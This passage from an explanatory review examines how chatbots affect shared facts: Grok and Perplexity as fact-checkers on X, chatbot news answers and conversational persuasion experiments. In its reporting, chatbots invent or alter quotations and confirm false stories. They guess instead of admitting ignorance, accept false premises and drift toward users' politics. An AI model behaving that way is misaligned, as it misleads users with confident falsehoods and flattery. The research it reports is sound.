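The researchers could not see who had used an LLM, so they inferred it from signs such as a comment's length and how predictable its wording was. Comments that looked LLM-assisted tended to echo the post they replied to, which reinforced existing views among people on the same side and softened disagreement between opponents. The reinforcement was the stronger effect, and polarization rose mostly among less active users, whose comments showed the most signs of LLM help. Hostility also fell in comments that people had apparently written themselves, perhaps because the tone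 of the forum had changed.

The ideological effect seems large enough to warrant caution. On a bell curve, moving from the middle to the top 30% is a change of about half a standard deviation, around four times the shift in policy views when Gauthier and colleagues switched X's ranking on. That is a lot for a tool that only some commenters used. The measure may also partly reflect style rather than opinion. If someone asks ChatGPT to polish a comment, it may add phrases that politicians use, making the comment look more partisan even if the person's views haven't changed. Wang and colleagues ran several checks to rule out other causes, including the 2022 midterm elections, but they measured what people posted, which may differ from what those people believe.

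### When the experts are wrong

Some critics worry that chatbots will indeed bring people's views closer together. *Will AI Revive the Centre?* argues that chatbots express conventional wisdom, that expert opinion is sometimes wrong, and that some views now on the fringe will turn out to be correct. It also argues that centrists like AI because it pushes dissent out of sight, and that rich people control the technology. The narrow range of views on the old network newscasts gives the worry some support.

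Shared training text makes errors harder to catch. Suppose three sources are each wrong about 10% of claims. If their errors are independent, all three will be wrong together about 0.1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If all three learned the same errors from the same text, that figure could be as high as 10%. A person who checks one chatbot's answer against two others would then feel reassured without learning anything new.

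The blog also says that expert opinion is not always moderate, whereas Burn-Murdoch treats the two as going together. For years, news organisations included lobbyists and sceptics in their climate coverage for the sake of balance, which made the coverage look moderate but moved it away from the science. A chatbot that aimed for the midpoint between the parties could do the same, because following the experts would sometimes mean siding with one party.

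Williams concedes much of this. Hvylya reports his warning that expert opinion is sometimes wrong and that less diversity in people's beliefs could be dangerous. But he replies that chatbots only need to be better than what people would realistically use instead. Smith adds that social media doesn't give everyone an equal voice either. Its most aggressive users get most of the attention, so moderate people's views are already marginal there.

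These replies work best for questions that experts have studied well and the public often gets wrong, such as vaccine safety. They are less convincing where the experts share a blind spot. New evidence can change what chatbots say, but usually only after the people whose writing they learn from or retrieve have accepted it, so chatbots may take a long time to reflect a correct view that few people hold at first.

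In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics*, the political scientists Henry Farrell and Hahrie Han argue that research on AI and democracy focuses too much on deliberation and too little on enduring publics, the lasting groups through which people act together. In a comment that Paper Trails reposted, Farrell says many people in AI would prefer "a version of democracy that gets rid of the politics". Voters with more accurate beliefs would still need parties, unions and movements to turn what they know into decisions, and the chatbot experiments don't measure what happens to these groups.

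Ghosh and colleagues propose redesigning chatbots to show several personas side by side, each with a different perspective, instead of one authoritative answer. They call for studies of how people respond to this. The design would probably suit a question about how many immigrants a country should admit better than one about whether Renee Good drove at an officer.

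## Chatbots as fact-checkers inside social media threads

The people who asked Grok about Renee Good's death asked publicly, under someone else's post, and the answers appeared in the same thread, where both sides could read them. X has let users call on Grok like this since March 2025. Perplexity, a company whose chatbot searches the web to answer questions, runs an X account that users can call on in the same way. Outsiders rarely see private chats with a chatbot, but these exchanges leave a public record of which posts people doubted and what answers they got.

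### What happens after someone tags the bot

A user who doubts a post typically replies to it with "@grok is this true?" Some write only Grok's name and expect it to infer their question from the thread. Grok can draw on live posts from X as well as web pages, so it may check a rumour against posts that are spreading it. It posts its answer as a reply, which anyone can like, share or dispute.

The answers come quickly. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, measured a median wait of 2.7 minutes in spring 2025, and Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, measured one of 59 seconds in early 2026. But Mei, Wolfe and colleagues, in *Grok in the Wild*, found that Grok replied to only about 62% of the posts that mentioned it between August and November 2025.

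Grok's answers are public, but usually hardly anyone except the person who asked seems to read them. After two days, half of the Grok replies that Mei and colleagues sampled had 20 views or fewer, while the posts that started those threads had a median of about 39,000. Users generally tag Grok hours after the original post, when most readers have moved on. A Community Note appears on the post itself, so everyone who sees the post from then on can see the note.

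### Who asks, and about what

Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, counted 1,671,841 English-language fact-checking requests to the two bots between February and September 2025, mostly about politics, economics and current events. These made up 7.6% of all interactions with the bots, which implies a total of about 22 million. Bobek and colleagues found a larger share, 17.8% of 169,137 Grok prompts in many languages, and Mei and colleagues found 21.7% of 41,735 interactions. Because the studies defined fact-checking differently, the share of interactions that include a fact-checking request can only be estimated roughly, at between one in 13 and one in five.

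People who ask Grok for fact-checks are much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse is true of people who ask Perplexity. Supporters of both parties, though, ask more often about posts by Republicans, and both bots were more likely to rate those posts inaccurate. Renault and colleagues note that earlier research using professional fact-checkers and ratings from ordinary people found the same pattern. The result is harder to blame on left-wing fact-checkers when Grok, Elon Musk's own chatbot, produces it too. But the bots learned from much of the same text, and the posts people ask about aren't a random sample of what either party's supporters write.

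Many of the posts that people question are true. Wack and Warren took a 10% sample of the requests to Grok in January and February 2026 that used phrases such as "is this true". Grok gave a clear verdict on 19,042 of the posts and rated 51.4% of them true. These are Grok's own verdicts. A second LLM classed about a quarter of the requests as rhetorical or not asking anything, and leaving those out raised the share rated true to 53.2%.

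This matters because someone who rejects a true report is as far from the shared facts as someone who believes a false one. Other fact-checking systems do little to help people recognise true reports. Only 8% of the verdicts from 39 professional fact-checking organisations were "true". Community Notes never displays notes confirming that a post is accurate, although volunteers wrote 2,981 of them on the posts in this sample.

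### Agreement with human fact-checkers

To test the bots' verdicts, Renault and colleagues had human fact-checkers rate 100 of the posts. They then calculated how often each bot agreed with a fact-checker and how often the fact-checkers agreed with each other. In September 2026 they released a revised version, the one Wack and Warren describe, which covers 1,555,275 requests and includes 188 posts rated by three professionals.

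| Comparison | Early 2026 version (100 posts) | September 2026 version (188 posts) |
|---|---|---|
| Grok with fact-checkers | 54.5% | 57.9% |
| Perplexity with fact-checkers | 57.7% | – |
| Fact-checkers with each other | 64.0% | 59.3% |

In the earlier version, both bots agreed with the fact-checkers significantly less often than the fact-checkers agreed with each other. In the later version, the gap for Grok almost disappeared, mostly because the fact-checkers agreed with each other less. Grok also did better in the earlier version when the researchers queried it through its developer interface. Some of its errors may therefore come from how X set it up to answer in threads rather than from the underlying model.

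Agreement is not the same as accuracy. Suppose, for simplicity, that every verdict is either "true" or "false", that each fact-checker is right with probability p, and that their mistakes are independent. Two fact-checkers then agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)².

For this to equal 64%, p has to be about 76%. A bot that was always right would agree with these fact-checkers only 76% of the time, because it would disagree whenever they were wrong. Grok's 54.5% agreement rate would mean it was right about 59% of the time. With the later figures, the same calculation gives 68% for Grok and 72% for a fact-checker. The true figures could be quite different, because real ratings include verdicts between true and false, and a bot that has learned the fact-checkers' mistakes will agree with them more often without being more accurate.

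The low agreement among professionals also suggests many of these posts were hard to rate. People tag Grok under jokes, predictions and half-true complaints as well as clear factual claims.

Comparing the bots with Community Notes raises a similar problem. *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* (Glauser, 2026) reports that, in the first version of the study by Renault and colleagues, the bots rated as true 21% to 28% of the posts that notes had marked as misleading. Some of these disagreements are probably not about facts. When Wack and Warren examined the notes displayed under posts that Grok had rated true, they found that 37.4% added context or corrected a detail without disputing the main claim. A genuine video, for example, can still mislead people about when it was filmed.

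Grok and Perplexity gave the same rating to 52.6% of the posts that both had checked. On 13.6%, one rated the post true and the other rated it false. The second figure is more worrying if chatbots are to bring people closer to the same facts, because a Republican who asked Grok and a Democrat who asked Perplexity would have received opposite answers on about one post in seven.

Contradictions don't seem to have become much rarer since. Wack and Warren used one of Perplexity's search models to check a sample of posts from 2026 data. Among the posts it could rate, its verdicts disagreed with 16% of Grok's "true" ratings and 20% of the "false" ones. These percentages exclude posts that Grok rated as mixed, so they aren't directly comparable with the 13.6%.

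### How people respond to the answers

In a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues found that the bots' fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate by about as much as professional fact-checks have in other studies. *Perceiving AI intervention does not compromise the persuasive effect of fact-checking* (Chae and Tewksbury, 2024) reports three experiments with 3,978 people in which fact-checks still worked when readers knew that AI had been involved. But *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2024) reports that an earlier LLM's fact-checks could make people worse at telling true headlines from false ones.

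In the experiment by Renault and colleagues, however, participants' responses split by party when they knew that a fact-check came from Grok. Naming Perplexity caused no such split. Grok's name appears on every reply it posts on X, so the same split is likely there. A correct answer from Grok may then do less to bring the parties closer to agreement than the same answer from a bot that people don't associate with either party.

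Nobody has measured how often users in real threads accept what Grok says. The closest evidence comes from Mei and colleagues, who sorted all kinds of interactions with Grok, not only fact-checks. Users argued with Grok in 13.5% of them, criticised it in 7.9% and praised it in 3.9%. Satisfied users may have said nothing, as may users who ignored the answer.

In 18.9% of interactions, users called on Grok to support their own argument, and some steered it towards the answer they wanted. One person asked Grok to explain the saying "birds of a feather flock together", then asked how it applied to people named in Jeffrey Epstein's birthday book. But Mei and colleagues saw little sycophancy. Grok often stood by its answers when users objected, and apologised when it found that it had relied on a poor source. This is encouraging, because other studies have found that chatbots drift towards the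 user's politics. However, Mei and colleagues formed this impression by reading conversations and did not measure sycophancy.

Grok's replies also attract less discussion than people's replies. *@GROKSET* (Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues, 2026) covers 182,707 threads from March to October 2025, many about elections, wars and vaccines. Within the same thread, Grok's posts got 8.3% fewer likes and 37.5% fewer replies than posts by people. The researchers think this is because a neutral bot has no identity or emotion for others to respond to. Alternatively, a clear answer may sometimes end the argument.

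*Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X* (Caramancion, 2026) found that corrections made through Grok drew less personal hostility than direct ones. Either explanation would fit this finding. Less hostility could be an advantage on X, where replies to opponents often turn into insults.

Readers get little help checking a chatbot's answer. Only 30.4% of the answers that Wack and Warren examined named a source or gave a link, while 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches and the rest offered no evidence. Community Notes normally come with sources.

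### Breaking news and images

Chatbots do best on claims that people have already debunked many times. Cameron Martel, a Johns Hopkins University researcher whom Glauser interviewed, points out that models have no existing body of text to rely on for breaking news. Retrieval helps only after someone has published something reliable.

DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) describes a flood of fake and recycled footage that users asked Grok to verify during the war in June 2025. According to AFP's *Grok churns out fake facts about Israel-Iran war* (2025), the DFRLab study found that Grok gave inaccurate answers and responded differently to the same prompts. NewsGuard reported that the X accounts of both Grok and Perplexity confirmed a false story that month that Chinese planes had carried military aid to Iran, so checking one bot against the other would have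 made users more confident in the false story.

Newer models still make such mistakes. From February 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked Grok 4, ChatGPT 5 and three versions of Gemini about circulating claims just before publishing its own articles, and again afterwards. In five months it recorded 39 major errors, 33 of them before publication. Of those 33, 27 concerned a picture or video, and 23 involved Grok. For example, Grok said that an AI-generated picture of burning ambulances showed a real arson attack in London, and that an old video of a fire in Saudi Arabia showed Tel Aviv under Iranian attack.

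Full Fact doesn't say how many questions it asked, so these numbers don't give an error rate. It also chose claims its staff thought worth debunking, which are probably harder than average. Google objected that the charity had used outdated models through a developer channel and said that Gemini's website consistently debunked the same claims. OpenAI made a similar point about ChatGPT and added that the charity had given the models links to posts instead of the images themselves. X didn't respond.

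Several models corrected themselves once Full Fact's articles were online, often citing them. Every model that had mistaken a fake picture of a Ryanair plane window for a real one got it right the second time. Other models didn't improve, and Grok corrected its answer about an invented quotation from Zohran Mamdani but then wrongly claimed that he was not the mayor of New York. The bots therefore depend heavily on human fact-checkers for new claims, much as Renée DiResta's note-writing bot did.

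On settled questions, recent chatbots do much better. For its October 2026 report *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the charity Full Fact asked several leading models the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks, on subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. None repeated the misinformation that surrounds the more sensitive topics, although some gave outdated answers or ignored differences between the nations of the UK. This test and the earlier one suggest that accuracy depends at least as much on how new a claim is, and whether it relies on an image, as on which chatbot people ask. People tend to ask Grok about posts within hours of their appearance, when a chatbot is least likely to find a reliable source.

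### Did Grok draw people away from Community Notes?

Someone who gets an answer from Grok in a minute has less reason to request a Community Note or write one. Bobek and colleagues found that the Grok request came first on 85.7% of posts that had both a request and a visible note. In Wack and Warren's sample from early 2026, only 3.3% of the posts people asked Grok about had a visible note when they collected the data, and the median note had appeared 7.3 hours after the first question.

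Participation in Community Notes fell after Grok arrived. The online publication Indicator describes a working paper in which Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou used data from the three months before the launch to project participation without Grok. In the three months after the launch, the numbers of contributors, note requests, new notes and ratings were all significantly below the projection. Renault and colleagues also found a substantial drop in new notes. They suspect that people use chatbots instead of notes, but say their data don't show that Grok caused the drop.

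The projection doesn't show that Grok caused the drop either, because anything else that changed in the spring of 2025 would look like an effect of Grok. The three months it relies on began shortly after a presidential election and included an inauguration, so activity might have fallen anyway as political news slowed. Contributors may also have been tiring, and Indicator reported signs of fatigue among them in October 2025. AI note-writers can't explain the first drop, since X let them in only later that year, but they make it hard to tell how Grok has affected human participation since then.

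Bobek and colleagues found that posts with more Grok requests were neither more nor less likely to attract requests for notes or to get a visible note. This doesn't rule out an effect. Every post they compared had at least one Grok request, so the comparison can't show what would have happened without Grok, and it can't detect volunteers who stopped contributing altogether. A comparison of languages or countries where people took up Grok at different speeds would be more convincing.

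If Grok is replacing notes, the change mainly harms people who never ask it anything. A user who would once have requested a note now asks Grok instead, and perhaps 20 people see the answer, while the tens of thousands who read the original post see no correction.

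## Chatbots as explainers of the news

On X, people mostly ask Grok about something another user has posted. In a private chat they can ask about the event itself, such as how many people died in an earthquake or why a city's bin collectors went on strike. The chatbot then has to find the facts, usually through retrieval, and explain them. It can make errors when it searches, picks sources, writes the summary or adds citations.

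### Finding the right page

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) describes a test in which journalists from 22 public broadcasters put 30 core questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. Leaving aside problems with sources, 47% of the answers to the seemingly easy question "How many people died in the Myanmar earthquake?" had a significant problem, compared with 9% of the answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

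The chatbot first turns the question into search queries, so a mistake in the question can carry over into the search. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six chatbots in February 2026 on 2,100 multiple-choice questions, each drawn from BBC articles published the same day. They also asked some extra questions in which they had changed a detail. One asked about the six survivors of an avalanche and offered, as a wrong answer, the BBC's description of the nine people who had died. Four models answered 88% to 96% of the ordinary questions correctly, but only between 19% (GPT-5) and 70% (Grok 4) of the altered ones. The researchers wrote the altered questions to mislead, so ordinary slips of memory would probably cause fewer wrong answers.

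The search then has to return an up-to-date page. A death toll can rise for weeks, and an article from the first day may rank above a later one. Weeks after Pope Francis died in April 2025, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini still named him as the current pope, and Copilot gave the date of his death in the same answer. When the BBC asked about bird flu, Copilot reported that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, based on an article from 2006.

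Most of the errors that Suzgun and colleagues classified came from this step. The chatbot found nothing useful in 39% of cases and misread the right page in only 3%. In another 33%, it found a page on the right subject that gave different details. For example, a BBC Hindi article put Indians at 7% of the world's merchant sailors, but chatbots found English pages that gave 10–12%. That might have satisfied someone who wanted a rough figure, so some of these errors are less serious than others. Still, every chatbot did worst in Hindi, with 79% of answers right on average against 89–91% in the other five languages, apparently in part because the chatbots relied on English sources.

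Five of the chatbots' underlying models would be poor guides to the day's news without web search. On the questions about the United States and Canada, models got 51–61% right with search off and 89–97% with it on. Random guessing would get 20%.

### Choosing among sources

A search usually returns more pages than the chatbot needs, and they may conflict. In a civil war such as Myanmar's, the government and its opponents may have reasons to publish different death tolls, so a careful answer would include who did the counting.

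Chatbots often don't say that a news source they cite is partisan. In September 2026 NewsGuard published an audit of 168 answers from seven chatbots about the coming midterm elections. According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), 48.2% of the answers cited at least one partisan site made to look like a local newspaper, and only one answer called such a site partisan. In Alaska, for instance, a voter couldn't tell from the names that The Alaska Independent belongs to American Independent Media and The Alaska Navigator to One Nation, a group aligned with the Republicans.

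The rate ranged from 70.8% for ChatGPT to 29.2% for Grok. If each chatbot answered the same number of questions, those rates represent 17 and 7 answers out of 24, a gap unlikely to be due to chance. With so few answers, the smaller gaps between other chatbots, such as Claude's 50% and Gemini's 41.7%, could easily be due to chance. Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. NewsGuard noted that the left-leaning networks had published much more often, which suggests that publishing more helps a site get cited, whether or not anyone is trying to influence the chatbots' answers.

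NewsGuard sells ratings of news sources, including through a $4.95-a-month browser extension that shows them inside ChatGPT and Gemini, so it gains if people worry about chatbots' sources. Its prompts also involved 12 partisan sites it had chosen, and ordinary election questions may turn up such sites less often. The audit counted citations rather than errors. A partisan site can report a candidate's voting record correctly and still leave out relevant facts, and a reader who doesn't know who runs the site has no reason to suspect this.

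Chatbots and AI summaries don't always choose worse sources than search engines. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026 and examined the AI Overviews that Google placed above its results. The sites the overviews cited were on average more credible than those on the first page of results, and almost 30% of the cited sites did not appear on that page.

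Different chatbots also draw on different sources for the same story. In the test by Suzgun and colleagues, Grok cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers, GPT-5 in 0.2% and Claude in none. The BBC tells AI companies' software to stay off its site, and the researchers think the gap may exist because some companies comply and others don't. Two people who ask different chatbots about the same event may therefore get answers drawn from different newsrooms, and those answers are more likely to differ on the facts when the newsrooms disagree.

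### Summaries, quotations and citations

After the chatbot retrieves pages, it summarizes them. In the earthquake example, it may combine an early death toll from one article with a later count of the injured from another, giving a picture that was not accurate on any day. Finland's public broadcaster, Yle, found that the chatbots often mixed articles from different dates in this way.

Chatbots can also misquote people. In the EBU and BBC study, 12% of the 1,053 answers with direct quotations had significant problems with those quotations. When the BBC asked why Birmingham's bin collectors had gone on strike, Perplexity gave two quotations that nobody could find and changed the wording of another. A union leader had said that members could not afford "savage pay cuts", which Perplexity quoted as "drastic pay reductions".

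Citations should let readers catch such errors. Xu and colleagues split Google's AI Overviews into 98,020 claims and found that the cited pages did not support 11.0% of them. The pages conflicted with 4.1% of the claims, and the text that the researchers could retrieve didn't address the rest of the unsupported ones. If each claim independently had an 11% chance of being unsupported, 69% of overviews with ten claims would contain at least one unsupported claim (1 − 0.89¹⁰). Claims in overviews that cited more credible sources were not noticeably better supported by them.

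Respectable links are therefore a poor guide to whether an answer is right. Forum AI, a company run by Meta's former head of news partnerships, found that the most polished answers with the strongest-looking citations were the most likely to contain factual errors, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026). Few readers would notice these errors, because only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links, according to Reeves's *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (2026), and people may well overstate how often they check.

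### Guessing

If the search finds nothing reliable, the best answer is that the chatbot doesn't know, but chatbots seldom say so. In the EBU and BBC study, they declined to answer 0.5% of questions, down from 3% in an earlier BBC test. In NewsGuard's tests, the share of questions they declined fell from 31% in August 2024 to zero a year later, as they gained web search.

OpenAI researchers, whom the EBU and BBC cite, say models guess because of the way companies train and test them. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even a guess with a 5% chance of being right then scores higher on average than "I don't know", so training models to do well on such tests will produce models that guess.

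Leading models differ widely in how often they accept a false premise in a question about the news. When Suzgun and colleagues replaced a true detail in news questions with a false one, GPT-5 accepted the false detail 64% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 20%.

One way to measure guessing is to take the questions a model didn't answer correctly and work out how often it gave a wrong answer instead of admitting ignorance:

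rate = wrong answers ÷ all questions the model did not answer correctly.

The rate covers only the questions a model doesn't get right, so it doesn't show how often the model is wrong overall. A model that gets 90 of 100 questions right and has a rate of 60% gives six wrong answers and, on the other four, warns that it lacks the answer. A model that gets only 40 right, with a rate of 10%, also gives six wrong answers. But when the first model lacks the answer, the user is more likely to get a false one than a warning. That matters most for breaking news, local stories and anything else that few people have written about. Web search supplies some of the information a model lacks, so a rate measured without it can't be read as an error rate for news.

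### How often the answers are wrong

The best known figure comes from the EBU and BBC, whose journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of 2,709 chatbot answers. The most common problem, at 31%, was sourcing, such as missing links or links that didn't support the text, so many of the problems were not factual errors. Gemini's sourcing was so poor that 76% of its answers had a significant problem of some kind, compared with 30–37% for the other three chatbots. The journalists had also told the chatbots to use their own broadcaster's reporting where possible, which most users don't do. They work for broadcasters that compete with these chatbots and want more control over how AI companies use their reporting.

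Other studies counted only factual errors, but in different ways. Forum AI's figure comes from Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

| Test | What counted as a failure | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| EBU and BBC, May–June 2025 | significant problem with accuracy, including quotations | 20% of answers |
| Suzgun and colleagues, February 2026 | wrong choice out of five | 12% of answers |
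| Suzgun and colleagues, one day in April 2026 | wrong answer in the chatbot's own words | 29–30% of answers |
| Forum AI, May 2026 | at least one factual error, election questions only | nearly 36% of answers |

The best four chatbots in the February test each got more than 90% of the multiple-choice questions right, compared with about 60% for the best systems on a similar test in 2022. But real users don't give a chatbot a list of answers to choose from, and they usually want a few paragraphs rather than one fact. A whole answer about the news still has a fair chance of containing a mistake, even though each fact in it is now likely to be right.

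Chatbots have been improving. On the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with significant problems of any kind fell from 51% to 37% in about six months. The share with significant accuracy problems fell less, from 31% to 25%. The EBU wanted to continue the study on a rolling basis (AIB, *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study*), but in July 2026 it was still citing the 2025 results (Advanced Television, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, 2026). Those results describe models now several generations old.

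Unlike these tests, NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) compares chatbots with what people would otherwise use. NewsGuard supplied 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025, and the two organisations wrote a neutral question and a leading one about each. In July they put all 30 questions to six chatbots and four search engines. One leading question asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, and every chatbot corrected the false premise.

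On average the chatbots debunked the false story about three-quarters of the time. The search engines failed to challenge it more often than the chatbots did, even though NPR judged them leniently. It counted a page of results as a failure only if every relevant link repeated the falsehood, so one good link was enough to pass, whether or not a user would have opened it. The AI summaries above the search results failed more often than the links below them. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, while Bing's failed to debunk most of the stories they appeared for.

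The finding that chatbots resist propaganda is fairly credible, because NewsGuard's business gains little from it and NPR did the scoring. But the test covered only 30 questions, which Google called rare and unrepresentative. NewsGuard had already investigated every story, so accurate accounts were probably easier to find than they would be for a new rumour. Some answers were only half right. For example, Meta AI attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers to the French magazine Le Point, which had never published it, and mentioned in its sixth paragraph that it couldn't find official confirmation.

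People checking a suspicious story thus seem to do better with a chatbot than with a page of links, but worse with some AI summaries. Far more people see the summaries, because Google shows them to anyone who searches.

### Whether people learn more

An accurate answer helps only if people take it in. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest relevant experiment. In October and November 2024, The Washington Post randomly assigned 37,561 readers who searched its site to get either the usual list of articles or the same list with an AI answer on top.

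Readers with AI answers got 69% more information on the most widely read topics, and the share who got any information on those topics rose from 37% to 55%. Their attention was also less concentrated, as the ten most popular topics made up 37% of what they consumed instead of 41%. People who hope for convergence would want this result, because readers had more in common without all reading about the same few stories.

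But these figures count every AI answer that appeared on the screen as read. If we count only the articles people opened, the most widely read topics reached 35% of readers with AI answers and 37% of those without. The gain in common information therefore depends on people having read the answers, and the experiment didn't test what they remembered. Stray and colleagues found that adding news to people's feeds did not measurably increase what they knew, so people don't necessarily learn from the news they see. All the answers also came from one newspaper's archive, whereas ordinary chatbots draw on sources that contradict each other.

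Studies that do test learning show no clear advantage for chatbots. In *Search or Chat?*, Yu, Karatoprak Ersen and colleagues (2026) asked 194 people to use either a search engine or a chatbot to research a debated question, such as whether to ban bottled water. Afterwards, the two groups did not differ significantly in how many new arguments they could list or how well they reasoned. With about 100 people in each group, the study was probably too small to detect a difference of less than about a quarter of a standard deviation. Studies by Melumad and Yun, with 10,462 participants in total, found that people gained shallower knowledge from LLM summaries than from web searches. The British study of political questions mentioned earlier found the two about equal.

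These topics were mostly not news, and people following an unfolding story may learn differently. The comparison also leaves out people who would otherwise have scrolled through a feed, and they matter most to the case for repair. People who left Facebook before the 2020 election became worse at recognising real events, so feeds do teach some news. To find out whether a chatbot would teach more, researchers would have to assign people to a chatbot or a feed for several weeks and then test what they know.

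### Who pays for the reporting

A chatbot can report the number of dead in Myanmar only because someone counted them. News organisations pay for much of that work with advertising and subscriptions, which both depend on people visiting their sites. Readers who get their answer from a chatbot have less reason to visit.

*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) found that, in searches from 2025, users clicked on a result in 8% of visits to pages with an AI Overview and 15% of visits to pages without one. People may get overviews mainly for questions that need no further reading, so this doesn't show that the overviews caused the gap. A randomised field experiment cited by Xu and colleagues gives stronger evidence. In it, AI Overviews cut clicks on ordinary results by 38%, and users were no more satisfied with their searches.

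The loss to publishers is harder to measure. A trade survey from mid-2025, also cited by Xu and colleagues, found that the median publisher's traffic from Google search had fallen by 10% from a year earlier. The music site Stereogum attributed a 70% loss of advertising revenue to AI Overviews, and a travel blog closed after its traffic fell by 90%, but these are extreme cases. Google showed overviews for 65% of searches phrased as questions and 10% of others, and showed them less often for searches about politics. Explanatory articles are therefore probably at greater risk of losing traffic than reports people look for by name. At least half of the pages cited in the overviews carried advertising, so publishers often lost income when people didn't visit them.

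A publisher can do better when it runs the AI itself. At The Washington Post, readers who got AI answers opened 18% fewer articles per search but searched so much more often that they read 6% more articles overall. Those extra searches took place on the Post's own site, whereas a publisher may get nothing from follow-up questions that people ask Google or ChatGPT.

Errors can also harm publishers. In BBC research from 2025, 42% of British adults said they would trust a news organisation less if an AI summary of its reporting contained mistakes, even though the organisation hadn't written the summary.

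Publishers can block AI companies' software or demand payment, and the BBC has threatened legal action over unauthorised copying. If many reliable newsrooms block or charge AI companies, a growing share of the pages that remain free to use will come from people who want chatbots to repeat them. Sites such as The Alaska Independent exist to spread a message and have little reason to charge for it. Morgan Wack, who also studied Grok's fact-checks, has found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce, according to NPR.

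This would show first in local news. If no reporter attends a council meeting, a chatbot asked about it can find only the council's press release or a partisan site, if anything, and many chatbots will still answer.

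## How a conversation with a chatbot changes minds

Since 2024, researchers have instructed chatbots to persuade people of a particular view in a conversation of about ten minutes. They did this first to correct false beliefs and later to win support for policies and candidates. Some have since used almost the same method to make people believe falsehoods.

### Talking people out of a conspiracy theory

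Many psychologists thought facts were of little use against conspiracy theories because believing such theories meets a need, such as feeling in control. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected instead that earlier corrections had been too general. People may believe the same theory for different reasons, which a standard rebuttal may not address.

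The researchers asked each participant to describe a conspiracy theory they found convincing and the evidence for it. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo condensed this into one sentence, and the participant rated how likely it was to be true, from 0 to 100. The researchers excluded anyone who gave a rating below 50 from the analysis. They then gave the model each participant's reasons and rating, and instructed it to argue the participant out of the belief. Participants knew they were talking to an AI. After three rounds, which took 8.4 minutes on average, they rated the sentence again. A control group chatted with the model about something unrelated, such as whether dogs are better than cats.

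Belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first experiment and by 12.3 points more in the second, or roughly a fifth of the original belief. In the first experiment, 27% of those who discussed their theory ended up below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the control group, so most people became less sure without changing sides. Even those who called the theory extremely important to their view of the world moved by about 6 points. A professional fact-checker reviewed 128 claims from a sample of the conversations and rated 127 true and one misleading.

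The researchers recontacted people from the first experiment after ten days and two months, and found no significant rebound. Only believers had these conversations, so the change brought them closer to everyone else on that question. The ordinary policy chats in *DeliberationBench*, by contrast, left opinions as spread out as before.

In June 2026 the journal *Science* attached a warning to the paper. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the public dataset contained stray rows from a coding error, and that the analysis had not applied the screening rules as the paper described. The finding looks sound despite these embarrassing errors. The corrected dataset, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, followed in September. It has 2,044 people in the main analyses instead of the 2,190 originally reported, but belief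 still falls by about 20%, and the drop is still present after two months. Brendan Nyhan, who co-led the Facebook experiment on like-minded sources, told Retraction Watch in *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments.

### Evidence or rapport

A chatbot could be persuasive because it is friendly and patient, because it is a machine with no obvious stake in the matter, or because it produces a lot of facts. *Just the facts* tested eight versions of the conversation on 1,297 people, and the effect persisted through most of the changes. According to a later paper by some of the same researchers, *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026), the effect depended on whether the model supplied relevant facts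 and evidence.

Appeals to a person's values don't seem to add much. In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) had an AI discuss the 2020 election with 1,802 Republicans who believed it had been fraudulent. One version tailored its arguments to the information each person mentioned and another to their values. Both reduced belief in fraud, with no significant difference between them, and belief fell most among those who had held it most firmly.

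In *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, an experiment with 955 people, the AI's arguments also worked when people thought a human was making them, ScienceUpFirst reports. For health-related conspiracy theories, being seen as an AI may even make a chatbot less persuasive, judging by the title of another paper, *Chatbots Reduce Health-Related Conspiracy Beliefs Not Because of but Despite Being Perceived as AI*. But a chatty style can help a chatbot overcome that disadvantage. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, describes a Penn State study in which people trusted a more conversational chatbot more, even when its information was badly wrong.

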